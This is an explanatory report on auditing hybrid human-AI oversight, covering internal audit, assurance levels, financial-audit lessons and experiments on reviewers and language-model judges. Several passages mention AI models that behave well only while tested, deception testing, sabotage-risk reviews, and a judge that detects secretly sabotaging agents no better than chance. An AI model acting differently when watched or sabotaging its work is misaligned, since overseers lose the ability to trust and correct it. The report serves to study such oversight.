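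### An internal audit before release

The agency's audit tests a control that is already running. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an audit process that a company can use while it is still building an AI system. A lot of later work on auditing algorithms draws on it. Schuett notes that this work uses "internal" more loosely, to mean that the auditors belong to the organisation but need not form a department that reports to the board.

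The process has five main stages. During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's ethical principles apply. In scoping the benefits system, they would ask whether software should draft refusals at all. During mapping, they work out who built each part, who made the important decisions and who will use the result. They interview these people and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing how each part could fail and how serious each failure would be.

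They then collect the documents they need for testing. These include a datasheet, which describes the training data's sources and gaps, and a model card, which gives the model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups. A missing document can itself be a finding, even before testing begins, for example when nobody at the agency can explain how the training claims were chosen.

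In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, focusing on the risks they identified earlier. They might give it claims from people with three employers or with payslips in another language. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, agree with the developers how to reduce the remaining risks, and write a report. The company can then fix the system, restrict its use or abandon it.

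Raji and colleagues illustrated the process with hypothetical products, so their paper shows how to organise an audit but not whether an audit prevents harm. The process also ends around the time of release, before any caseworker has handled a real queue, so it could not reveal the 14 unopened files. It could reveal that the agency had planned no human review, or had given reviewers no access to payslips.

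### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that companies building the most capable AI models need a full internal audit function that reports directly to the board. His main reason is that a developer's tests of its own models can mislead it. The company may never test for some dangerous ability, or a laboratory result may not hold outside the laboratory. Researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying result. A model might even behave well only because it is being tested. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, check whether early results predict later ones, and challenge biased interpretations in the meetings where staff discuss results.

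Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety rules. When Schuett wrote, the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who decide whether to pause have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors have less to lose by finding them inadequate. Schuett adds that internal auditors could give the board a second source of information and let employees report misconduct without sending sensitive material outside the company.

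Schuett names three limits of internal audit. It slows things down, and staff may resist it if they fear it will expose flaws in their work. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence it, even if it is formally independent. Its value also depends on the auditors, few of whom know both AI and auditing. Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these limits, but he argues by analogy with other industries. He had no results from AI developers to test his view, since none of the leading companies appeared to have an internal audit function.

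The second limit seems the most serious for a hybrid scheme. An engineer who can retune an automated auditor and a manager who can set a reviewer's daily target may both want the flags to stop. If that manager can also influence internal audit, all three checks share a weakness, and adding internal audit gives less protection than it appears to.

### Scope, staff, frequency and access

Gomez and colleagues turn Schuett's proposal into four practical choices. The first is what to audit. A model-level audit tests the AI model's own behaviour and safeguards. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is the most expensive kind and its results go out of date fastest. A system-level audit tests the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who may decide, who must be told and who can overrule whom. It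 costs least and its findings last longest, but it can miss what is happening at the technical level. Before the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, the company had risk registers and incident procedures, yet it left a known vulnerability unpatched.

A hybrid scheme needs at least the last two kinds. The flags and the hold on the letter are part of the system, and the caseworker's authority to overturn a refusal is part of governance. An auditor who reads only the rules might confirm that she has this authority but miss that her screen has no button for using it.

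An in-house audit team knows the organisation and can see sensitive material without sending it outside, though outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but knows less about how people work at the company and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced function to a shared one and then to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

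Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. This schedule suits rules about who may overrule whom better than it suits models. Leading developers have issued a major release roughly every 110 days, so by the time of the next yearly audit, the previous one would describe a model about three releases old. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits for the fastest-changing areas, and quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident. But each audit takes time from the people being audited. If the agency audited its review step every month, caseworkers would spend hours explaining their work instead of working on files.

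The last choice, access, determines how strong a conclusion the auditors can reach. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, and procedures show how it plans to do it. Only interviews, incident records and observation of daily work show whether people follow the procedures, and only technical material such as logs and models shows what the software did. The agency's auditors could have found the four-minute target from policies and procedures alone, but they needed the log to find the unopened files.

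Companies can limit the danger of giving such access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, see the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, another testing organisation, did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions, which are a weaker basis for a review. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who cannot get the evidence they need should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

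### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders need to know how strong an auditor's conclusion is before they rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for external audits of leading developers.

| Level | Typical duration | Example of a possible conclusion | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Tests of one system found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
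| 2, moderate | Months | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company is keeping to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

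At level 1, the auditor tests a system from outside, sees a limited set of documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor also examines sample logs, past incidents and records of decisions, and interviews staff in several departments. At level 3, the auditor has full access to the models and may investigate anything. At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive them, and the audit adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and several teams working independently of one another.

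A developer's claim that people review every serious flag would be hard to test below level 2. At level 1, an auditor could confirm that the written policy requires the review. To find out whether staff carry it out, the auditor would need logs and interviews, and even then the result would cover only the teams sampled.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 audits were immediately achievable. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and the protection of trade secrets. They described levels 3 and 4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought both could become so in 2027 if substantial investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for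 levels 3 and 4.

The levels are meant to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. The auditor may examine a company's safest product while a riskier one runs elsewhere. Someone may change a filter or an instruction after the audit. Parts that work well separately may also work badly together, and hybrid schemes seem especially prone to this. An auditor could find that the agency's automated auditor catches 90% of harmful decisions and that its caseworkers recognise 80% of those, then approve both without calculating that together they stop only 72%.

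Brundage and colleagues do not consider an internal audit function independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. This conflicts less with Schuett than it appears to, because a board can learn a great deal from its own auditors about whether its reviewers are coping, while a claimant, regulator or insurer has reason to want a second opinion from someone the agency does not employ.

### The record of financial auditing

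Financial auditing has had decades of law, professional training and inspection, so its record gives some idea of what AI auditing could achieve under good conditions. Schuett lists studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These associations are encouraging but hard to interpret, because well-run companies may be more likely both to pay for good auditors and to avoid fraud.

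Reports on internal controls come closer to showing whether a human check works. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of companies listed in the United States must report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and at larger companies the external auditor must also give an opinion. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) found that companies with reported weaknesses had less reliable earnings figures. The figures improved at companies whose auditors confirmed the repairs, compared with companies that had not repaired their weaknesses. The study did not assign repairs at random, but it supports the practice of verifying a repair before closing a finding.

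Auditors also fail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects completed audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Its inspectors repeatedly find audits that fell short, including some by the largest firms. A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and the share of deficient audits among those inspected does not apply to all audits, because the inspectors choose many that look risky. But if trained auditors with settled rules sometimes sign opinions without enough evidence, an organisation should not assume that its AI auditors never will, and somebody needs to inspect their work too.

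One reason auditors misreport is the way they are paid. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random selection of plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later rewarded accuracy. Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

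The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's safety. Even so, the experiment is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect both the report and the behaviour of the organisation under audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result and that no single client should provide much of an auditor's income. They add that these rules may not be enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. As a further safeguard, based on the back-checks in Gujarat, a second team could repeat part of every audit, with that part chosen after the first team has submitted its results.

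### Continuous auditing and bank alerts

In continuous auditing, software tests controls all the time, so auditors no longer wait for the next scheduled visit. At the agency, a program could compare the log with the letters every night and list each flagged refusal that went out before a caseworker opened the file. The auditors would have learned of the problem in January and could have avoided asking busy managers for records in July. Gomez and colleagues expect the method to work best for system-level controls, where a log can show whether something happened.

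It requires engineers to build and maintain it, skills that many audit departments lack, and safe storage for a lot of sensitive data. Someone also has to check the checking software, which creates what Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress", though planted errors can stop it in practice. The nightly program can also miss unread files, because caseworkers who learn that it counts unopened ones may open each file for a second and close it again.

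An audit can also go out of date without anyone breaking a rule. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and its safety settings. If the company changes one of them, the conclusion lapses or drops to a lower level until someone reviews it. The agency could apply this to its planted-error tests, so that the December result would expire as soon as the engineers replaced the automated auditor.

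Banks have long run automated checks on this scale. To detect money laundering, software screens payments for suspicious patterns, and analysts dismiss each alert or investigate it and, if necessary, report it to the authorities. This is a flag-and-review design, but true cases are much rarer than at the benefits agency. Suppose a bank screens 10 million payments a month, of which 1,000 are criminal. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so precision is about 8%. At 20 minutes an alert, the review takes more than 3,600 hours a month, which is the work of about 24 full-time staff.

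Regulators can punish a bank for failing to report a suspicious payment, but nobody punishes it for an unnecessary alert, so banks have reason to tolerate many false alerts. Banks also rarely learn whether a payment they reported was criminal, which makes it hard to retrain the software or judge the analysts. A benefits agency gets better feedback, since appeals eventually show that some refusals were wrong.

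Below-the-line testing is a banking practice worth copying. Analysts examine a sample of payments that scored just under the alert threshold, and if they find many suspicious ones, the bank lowers the threshold. This finds missed cases with less reviewing than a random sample of all unflagged payments would take. It does not find cases the software scored very low, so the random sample is still necessary.

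### What surveys of auditors report

According to Loupe (2026), 77% of internal audit functions include assessments of AI in their plans. The Internal Audit Foundation and AuditBoard, a software company, surveyed more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America about fraud that uses AI (The IIA, 2026). Of these leaders, 51% said that they advised management on AI-related governance or policy, and fewer than 40% thought that their function was adequately prepared to detect such fraud.

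Planning an assessment or giving advice does not test a control. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, reports that most organisations have a policy on AI but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors are often the ones who find errors, but only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. At the benefits agency, that would mean discovering the unopened files only after the refusals had been sent.

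Many auditors also doubt their own ability to audit AI. Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times* reports on a late 2025 survey, sponsored by AuditBoard, in which only 28% of respondents were confident that they could audit AI risks effectively. In the same survey, 63% said that their organisation had no formal framework for governing AI or statement of how much AI risk it would accept. Auditors in those organisations would have trouble writing the last line of the agency's finding, because nobody has told them what miss rate is acceptable. External auditors see similar gaps. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* describes a spring 2026 survey of audit partners in which 33% mentioned a lack of in-house expertise and 26% mentioned poor documentation of models and the reasoning behind decisions.

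The much higher figures in some headlines concern auditors who use AI in their own work. In a webinar poll of 161 chief audit executives in May 2026, the research company Gartner (2026) found that 93% of audit functions used AI to some extent. Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (2026) reports that, of 743 respondents in Gartner's polling, 60% used AI to draft findings, ratings or reports, but only 30% used it to test controls. Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026), based on a survey of more than 200 internal auditors worldwide, found that 24% had automated testing and sampling. Optro sells audit software, so it benefits if auditors seem to be falling behind. People who attend a webinar on AI may also be more interested in it than their colleagues are.

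The Optro survey also found that 26% of functions revise their audit plan less than once a year. An AI system could go through several versions before such a function reconsidered whether to audit it.

### What transfers to AI, and what does not

The separation of roles transfers well to AI oversight. It is easy to add to an organisation chart, and it is just as useful with AI for someone other than the head of claims to test the reviewers in that department. Testing design and operation separately and checking a repair with new evidence also transfer well. These practices suit the human half of a hybrid scheme better than the software. Auditors have long checked whether the person who signs a payment has looked at the invoice, and a reviewer who signs off a benefits decision without opening the file presents the same kind of problem.

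AI auditing cannot rely on settled standards as financial auditing does, because AI has few of them. A financial auditor compares accounts with a recognised set of rules, such as the international standards or those used in the United States, and has an established idea of how large an error must be to matter. Schuett examined six conditions for good audits of information technology and found difficulties in applying each to AI. The most important condition here is a sound audit method. None yet existed for the most capable models, partly because there was no agreement on what good safety practice was, and any method might soon be out of date.

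This problem is smaller for a benefits agency than for a developer of general-purpose models. The law determines who qualifies for a benefit, so an auditor can usually tell whether a refusal was correct. The agency still has to choose an acceptable miss rate, but it can do so before the audit and publish the rate. For an AI system that gives open-ended advice, experts may disagree about which answers are harmful, so a measured miss rate would partly depend on whose opinion the auditor used.

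Stable systems are the other missing condition. Auditors can use a sample of last spring's payments to learn about this spring's if the same people follow the same procedure. But a supplier can change a language model overnight, which also changes the reviewers' task because a new model makes different mistakes. Brundage and colleagues point out that there is still no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Until there is, an organisation could repeat the planted-error test after any change to the AI system, the automated auditor or the reviewers' workload, before relying on the old result.

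## Experiments on people who review AI decisions

An organisation can plant errors to see how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Researchers can also measure how an AI system's advice changes what people do by giving the advice to some people and withholding it from others. Most such experiments test only the human half of a hybrid scheme. A person sees a recommendation and makes the final decision, but no automated auditor flags the doubtful cases.

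### Following bad advice

Some of the best-known early experiments concerned bail. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a score from a statistical model predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the model alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, add that the score reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but that its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

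In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) studied lending as well as bail. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk about these experiments, reports that participants who saw scores also became more averse to risk. This matters for decisions like bail, where a judge must consider the defendant's liberty as well as risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that better predictions may not produce better decisions when officials must balance risk against other goals.

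In the bail experiments, the model predicted better than the participants, so following it was usually sensible. Other researchers have tested how people respond to wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The same work describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

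Professionals might be better at stopping a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group decided without help. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

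Despite the warning, participants followed the generic system as readily as others followed the fair one. Neither system had much influence, as participants chose an applicant graded two steps above the other only about 55% of the time. People who decided without help slightly favoured women. Those with the fair system showed no such preference, while those with the generic system discriminated against women and Italians.

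Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and not automation bias. Aversion fits the finding that participants ignored most of the advice, although most would have earned more by following it. But the little advice they did take still pushed their choices towards discrimination, which fits automation bias. Participants were paid for choosing applicants who performed well, regardless of fairness, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers would behave if their job were to prevent discrimination. The incentive may have been realistic, though, because in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

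Participants in a University of Washington experiment seem to have followed biased advice more closely than those in the European study. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. With nothing else to separate these candidates, even a weak recommendation could decide the choice. Participants in the European study could use differences in education, income and interview scores. Wrongful advice may therefore be most dangerous at the benefits agency when a claim is finely balanced and the caseworker has no strong view.

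### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer may follow some bad advice and still improve the results overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI system performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, as in universal approval.

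Vaccaro and colleagues compared such different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People working with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54).

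In one of these experiments, for example, participants had the same interface and an equally accurate AI system for two tasks, but they were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews and good at identifying birds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives comparable figures from an experiment by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians worked on diagnoses with or without GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed.

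| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over an AI system's. If so, a caseworker who understands housing costs better than an AI benefits system would improve its decisions on housing, but could make its decisions worse in areas she knows less well. An agency should therefore measure how well reviewers perform in each area before letting them make the final decision in all of them.

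The comparison with the better of the two is demanding. An organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI system will perform better, and it may need a person to answer for the decision either way. The results also varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall gain or loss.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35,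 −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so the loss has not clearly grown.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers themselves at each stage and had an AI agent from another model family check more papers. They warn that different models may still make similar errors, which is again the problem of correlated misses. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments. Because peer review takes time, the results provide little evidence about the newest models.

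Both analyses measure average performance, not whether reviewers prevent serious harm. A caseworker who wrongly changes ten small payments but stops one eviction would lower the agency's accuracy, and many people would still want her to keep the power to intervene.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Reviewers can also overrule a system that is right. American judges often override risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence that judges rely on the scores too much. The first randomised trial of such a score in real courts had a sample of 1,891. Some judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk from a few recorded facts. They followed 70% of the recommendations, and their rates of false alarms and misses did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool.

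Judges would have reached many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% figure does not measure its influence. Not every override was a mistake, either. In an analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did and made cash bail decisions too harsh. Existing risk tools are only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who later broke the conditions of release and one who did not, the pretrial tools in one review gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

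Some overrides look like mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges using a sentencing tool in Virginia departed from its advice according to the defendant's age, marital status and employment, usually towards leniency. The judges also departed from it according to race, and gave Black defendants longer sentences. In a study of bail, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated decisions by a machine-learning model and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates required assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge.

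Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges and found that a few outperformed the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm did not have, while the others reacted to details that were easy to notice but mattered little.

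This would be a reason for the benefits agency to track the results of each caseworker's overrides separately. If one caseworker's overrides usually survive appeal and another's usually fail, a single override rate for the office would not show the difference. The finding is tentative because it is based on only 62 judges. Some reviewers will also look better than others by luck, so the agency would have to confirm the difference on new cases before giving anyone more discretion.

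### Reviewers who do the work again

Some reviewers redo the task from the beginning instead of accepting the AI system's output or overruling it selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for two test exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

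Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the model's. They soon found they didn't have time for this, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One complained, "You still had to read everything." Another said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits, even though they knew the task was oversight.

After discussing the problem, participants proposed checking only some of the answers. They would look at tests with no points or full points, where they expected the model to make more mistakes, or at students who might fail if they lost one point. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check. This choice determines which errors the reviewer can find. A grader who checks only tests with full marks can catch undeserved points but will miss students whom the model marked too harshly.

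In the second part of the workshops, participants designed screens for the job. One group included a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, to avoid encouraging reviewers to judge every test. Another group separated finding errors from correcting them. Faas and colleagues recorded how people approached the work and how they felt about it. They did not compare how many errors people found with each approach, so these designs still need testing.

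### Tests of the remedies

An organisation could ask its reviewers to judge each case before they see the recommendation. The evidence suggests that people then rarely change their minds. In a 2019 bail experiment (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*), participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice. That figure does not measure whether the changes made the predictions more accurate.

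Judging first seems to work better if the reviewer does not have to reconcile the two opinions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has repeatedly improved accuracy. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes one such method, by Yáñez and colleagues, that uses the confidence of each person and machine to combine their judgements. Adding people improved the results even on tasks where the machine was stronger. The benefits agency could have a caseworker and the AI system decide separately, then send their disagreements to a second caseworker. But a caseworker would have to read every file, which took 8,333 hours in the earlier example.

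There is weaker evidence that it helps to show people how confident the AI system is. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations that displayed the system's confidence did not perform significantly differently from those that did not. The participants in the grading workshops still wanted confidence scores, and one said they would start with the answers the model was least certain about. That would help reviewers divide their time, but would not help them find answers that the model got wrong with high confidence.

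The findings on explanations conflict. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, but in their 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance more when it came with explanations. This does not show that explanations help people find errors, because if an AI system is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow it will also raise their scores. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, explanations swayed people without making them significantly more accurate.

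Berger and colleagues may have found part of the reason for the conflict. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and noted which experiments gave outcome feedback by telling participants the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, reviewers cannot learn which explanations to trust. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), although this estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero.

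None of the experiments that Berger and colleagues examined assigned feedback at random, so some other feature of those studies may explain the difference. Research on bail predictions provides some further support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that lay people were much less accurate in studies without immediate feedback than in a study that provided it. But in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers say that participants in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

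These findings support training people on practice cases with known answers. Telling them about a system's faults is easier, but the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make participants less willing to follow the discriminatory system than the fair one. The professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. At the benefits agency, planted errors could give reviewers that feedback within a day, long before any appeal.

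Holding reviewers accountable is harder to test in a laboratory. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues raised the stakes with money, and found that participants became more responsive to the machine's advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or for avoiding one type of error. An organisation that rewards agreement can therefore expect its reviewers to agree with the machine more often, whether or not their decisions improve. Money is an imperfect substitute for having to defend a refusal before a tribunal, so these results don't show whether a duty to give reasons would make caseworkers read more carefully.

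Reviewers at an overloaded agency would probably ask first for a lower workload, and the grading workshops show why. But Faas and colleagues gave every group the same 20 minutes, so their study cannot show how much extra time would help. The evidence is better for dividing the work between person and machine. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which each handled different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their estimated gain was uncertain (g = 0.22, −0.42 to 0.87). A caseworker might check whether a claimant's hardship is genuine while software checks the sums, so that she need not repeat work the software does well.

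Of these remedies, statistically combining independent judgements has the clearest record of improving accuracy. Feedback and division of labour look promising, but researchers have mostly compared studies that happened to differ in these respects. Paying people to agree changed how often they followed advice, and confidence displays had no reliable effect on performance.

### Rare errors and long shifts

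According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis was a single session with a median of 30 cases and no practice or feedback. At the benefits agency, where one decision in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who read 30 decisions would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one harmful decision. To see ten, she would have to read about 2,000, which at five minutes each would take 167 hours, longer than most experimenters can keep participants.

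Experimenters usually choose tasks on which the AI makes frequent errors. The AI system in the hotel and bird experiments was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so participants had more reason to stay suspicious than a caseworker does, and the share of errors they caught could overestimate what a caseworker would catch. It could also be an underestimate, since a caseworker who gets regular feedback might learn over months what a participant cannot learn in half an hour. These two differences may not cancel out.

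Short sessions also cannot show whether people rely on the system more as they get used to it. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence fell over time, but judges there used a simple score and had wide discretion to ignore it. A caseworker with a daily target and a fluent language model might instead come to rely on the model more. An agency could test this by planting errors at their natural rate over several months and randomly assigning some caseworkers to shorter queues. It could then compare how many errors each group caught at the start and end of a shift, and in the first and last weeks of the trial.

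## Experiments on automated auditors and on people working with them

Researchers have also tested automated auditors, usually language-model judges, and compared them with people working alone or with a judge's help.

### How a language-model judge reaches a verdict

A language-model judge needs written criteria, an output to check and, ideally, evidence to check it against. To check a refusal letter, it would need the claimant's file and the regulations. Without the file, it could assess only whether the letter sounds plausible.

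In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a judge at Google DeepMind that checks single sentences from another model's answers. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence. Because a language model can give different verdicts on the same case, the researchers ran the judge 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common rating as its verdict. The share of valid runs that gave this rating served as its confidence. If 40 of 50 valid runs rate a sentence inaccurate, the verdict is "inaccurate" with 80% confidence.

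Developers calibrate a judge by comparing its confidence with how often it matches labels from people. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The agency can then choose a confidence threshold, accept verdicts above it and send the remaining cases to a caseworker. But wrong labels make the measured accuracy unreliable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, accepted test sets only if at least 90% of their labels were correct, so even a perfect judge could score as low as 90% on them.

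A well-calibrated judge may still be poor at choosing which cases to send to people. If it is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every case, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how well the confidence reported by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet reported more confidence in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration but did not necessarily improve this separation.

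### How accurate judges are, and what they favour

Accuracy varies greatly between tasks. DeepMind's judge matched the label on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three sets of cases involving deception. It was right in 81.7% of cases in two of the sets. In the third, which contained records of AI agents that might have secretly sabotaged their work, it was right in only 57.8% of 64 cases. On these tests, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so a confidence threshold would have sent reviewers a more or less arbitrary selection of cases.

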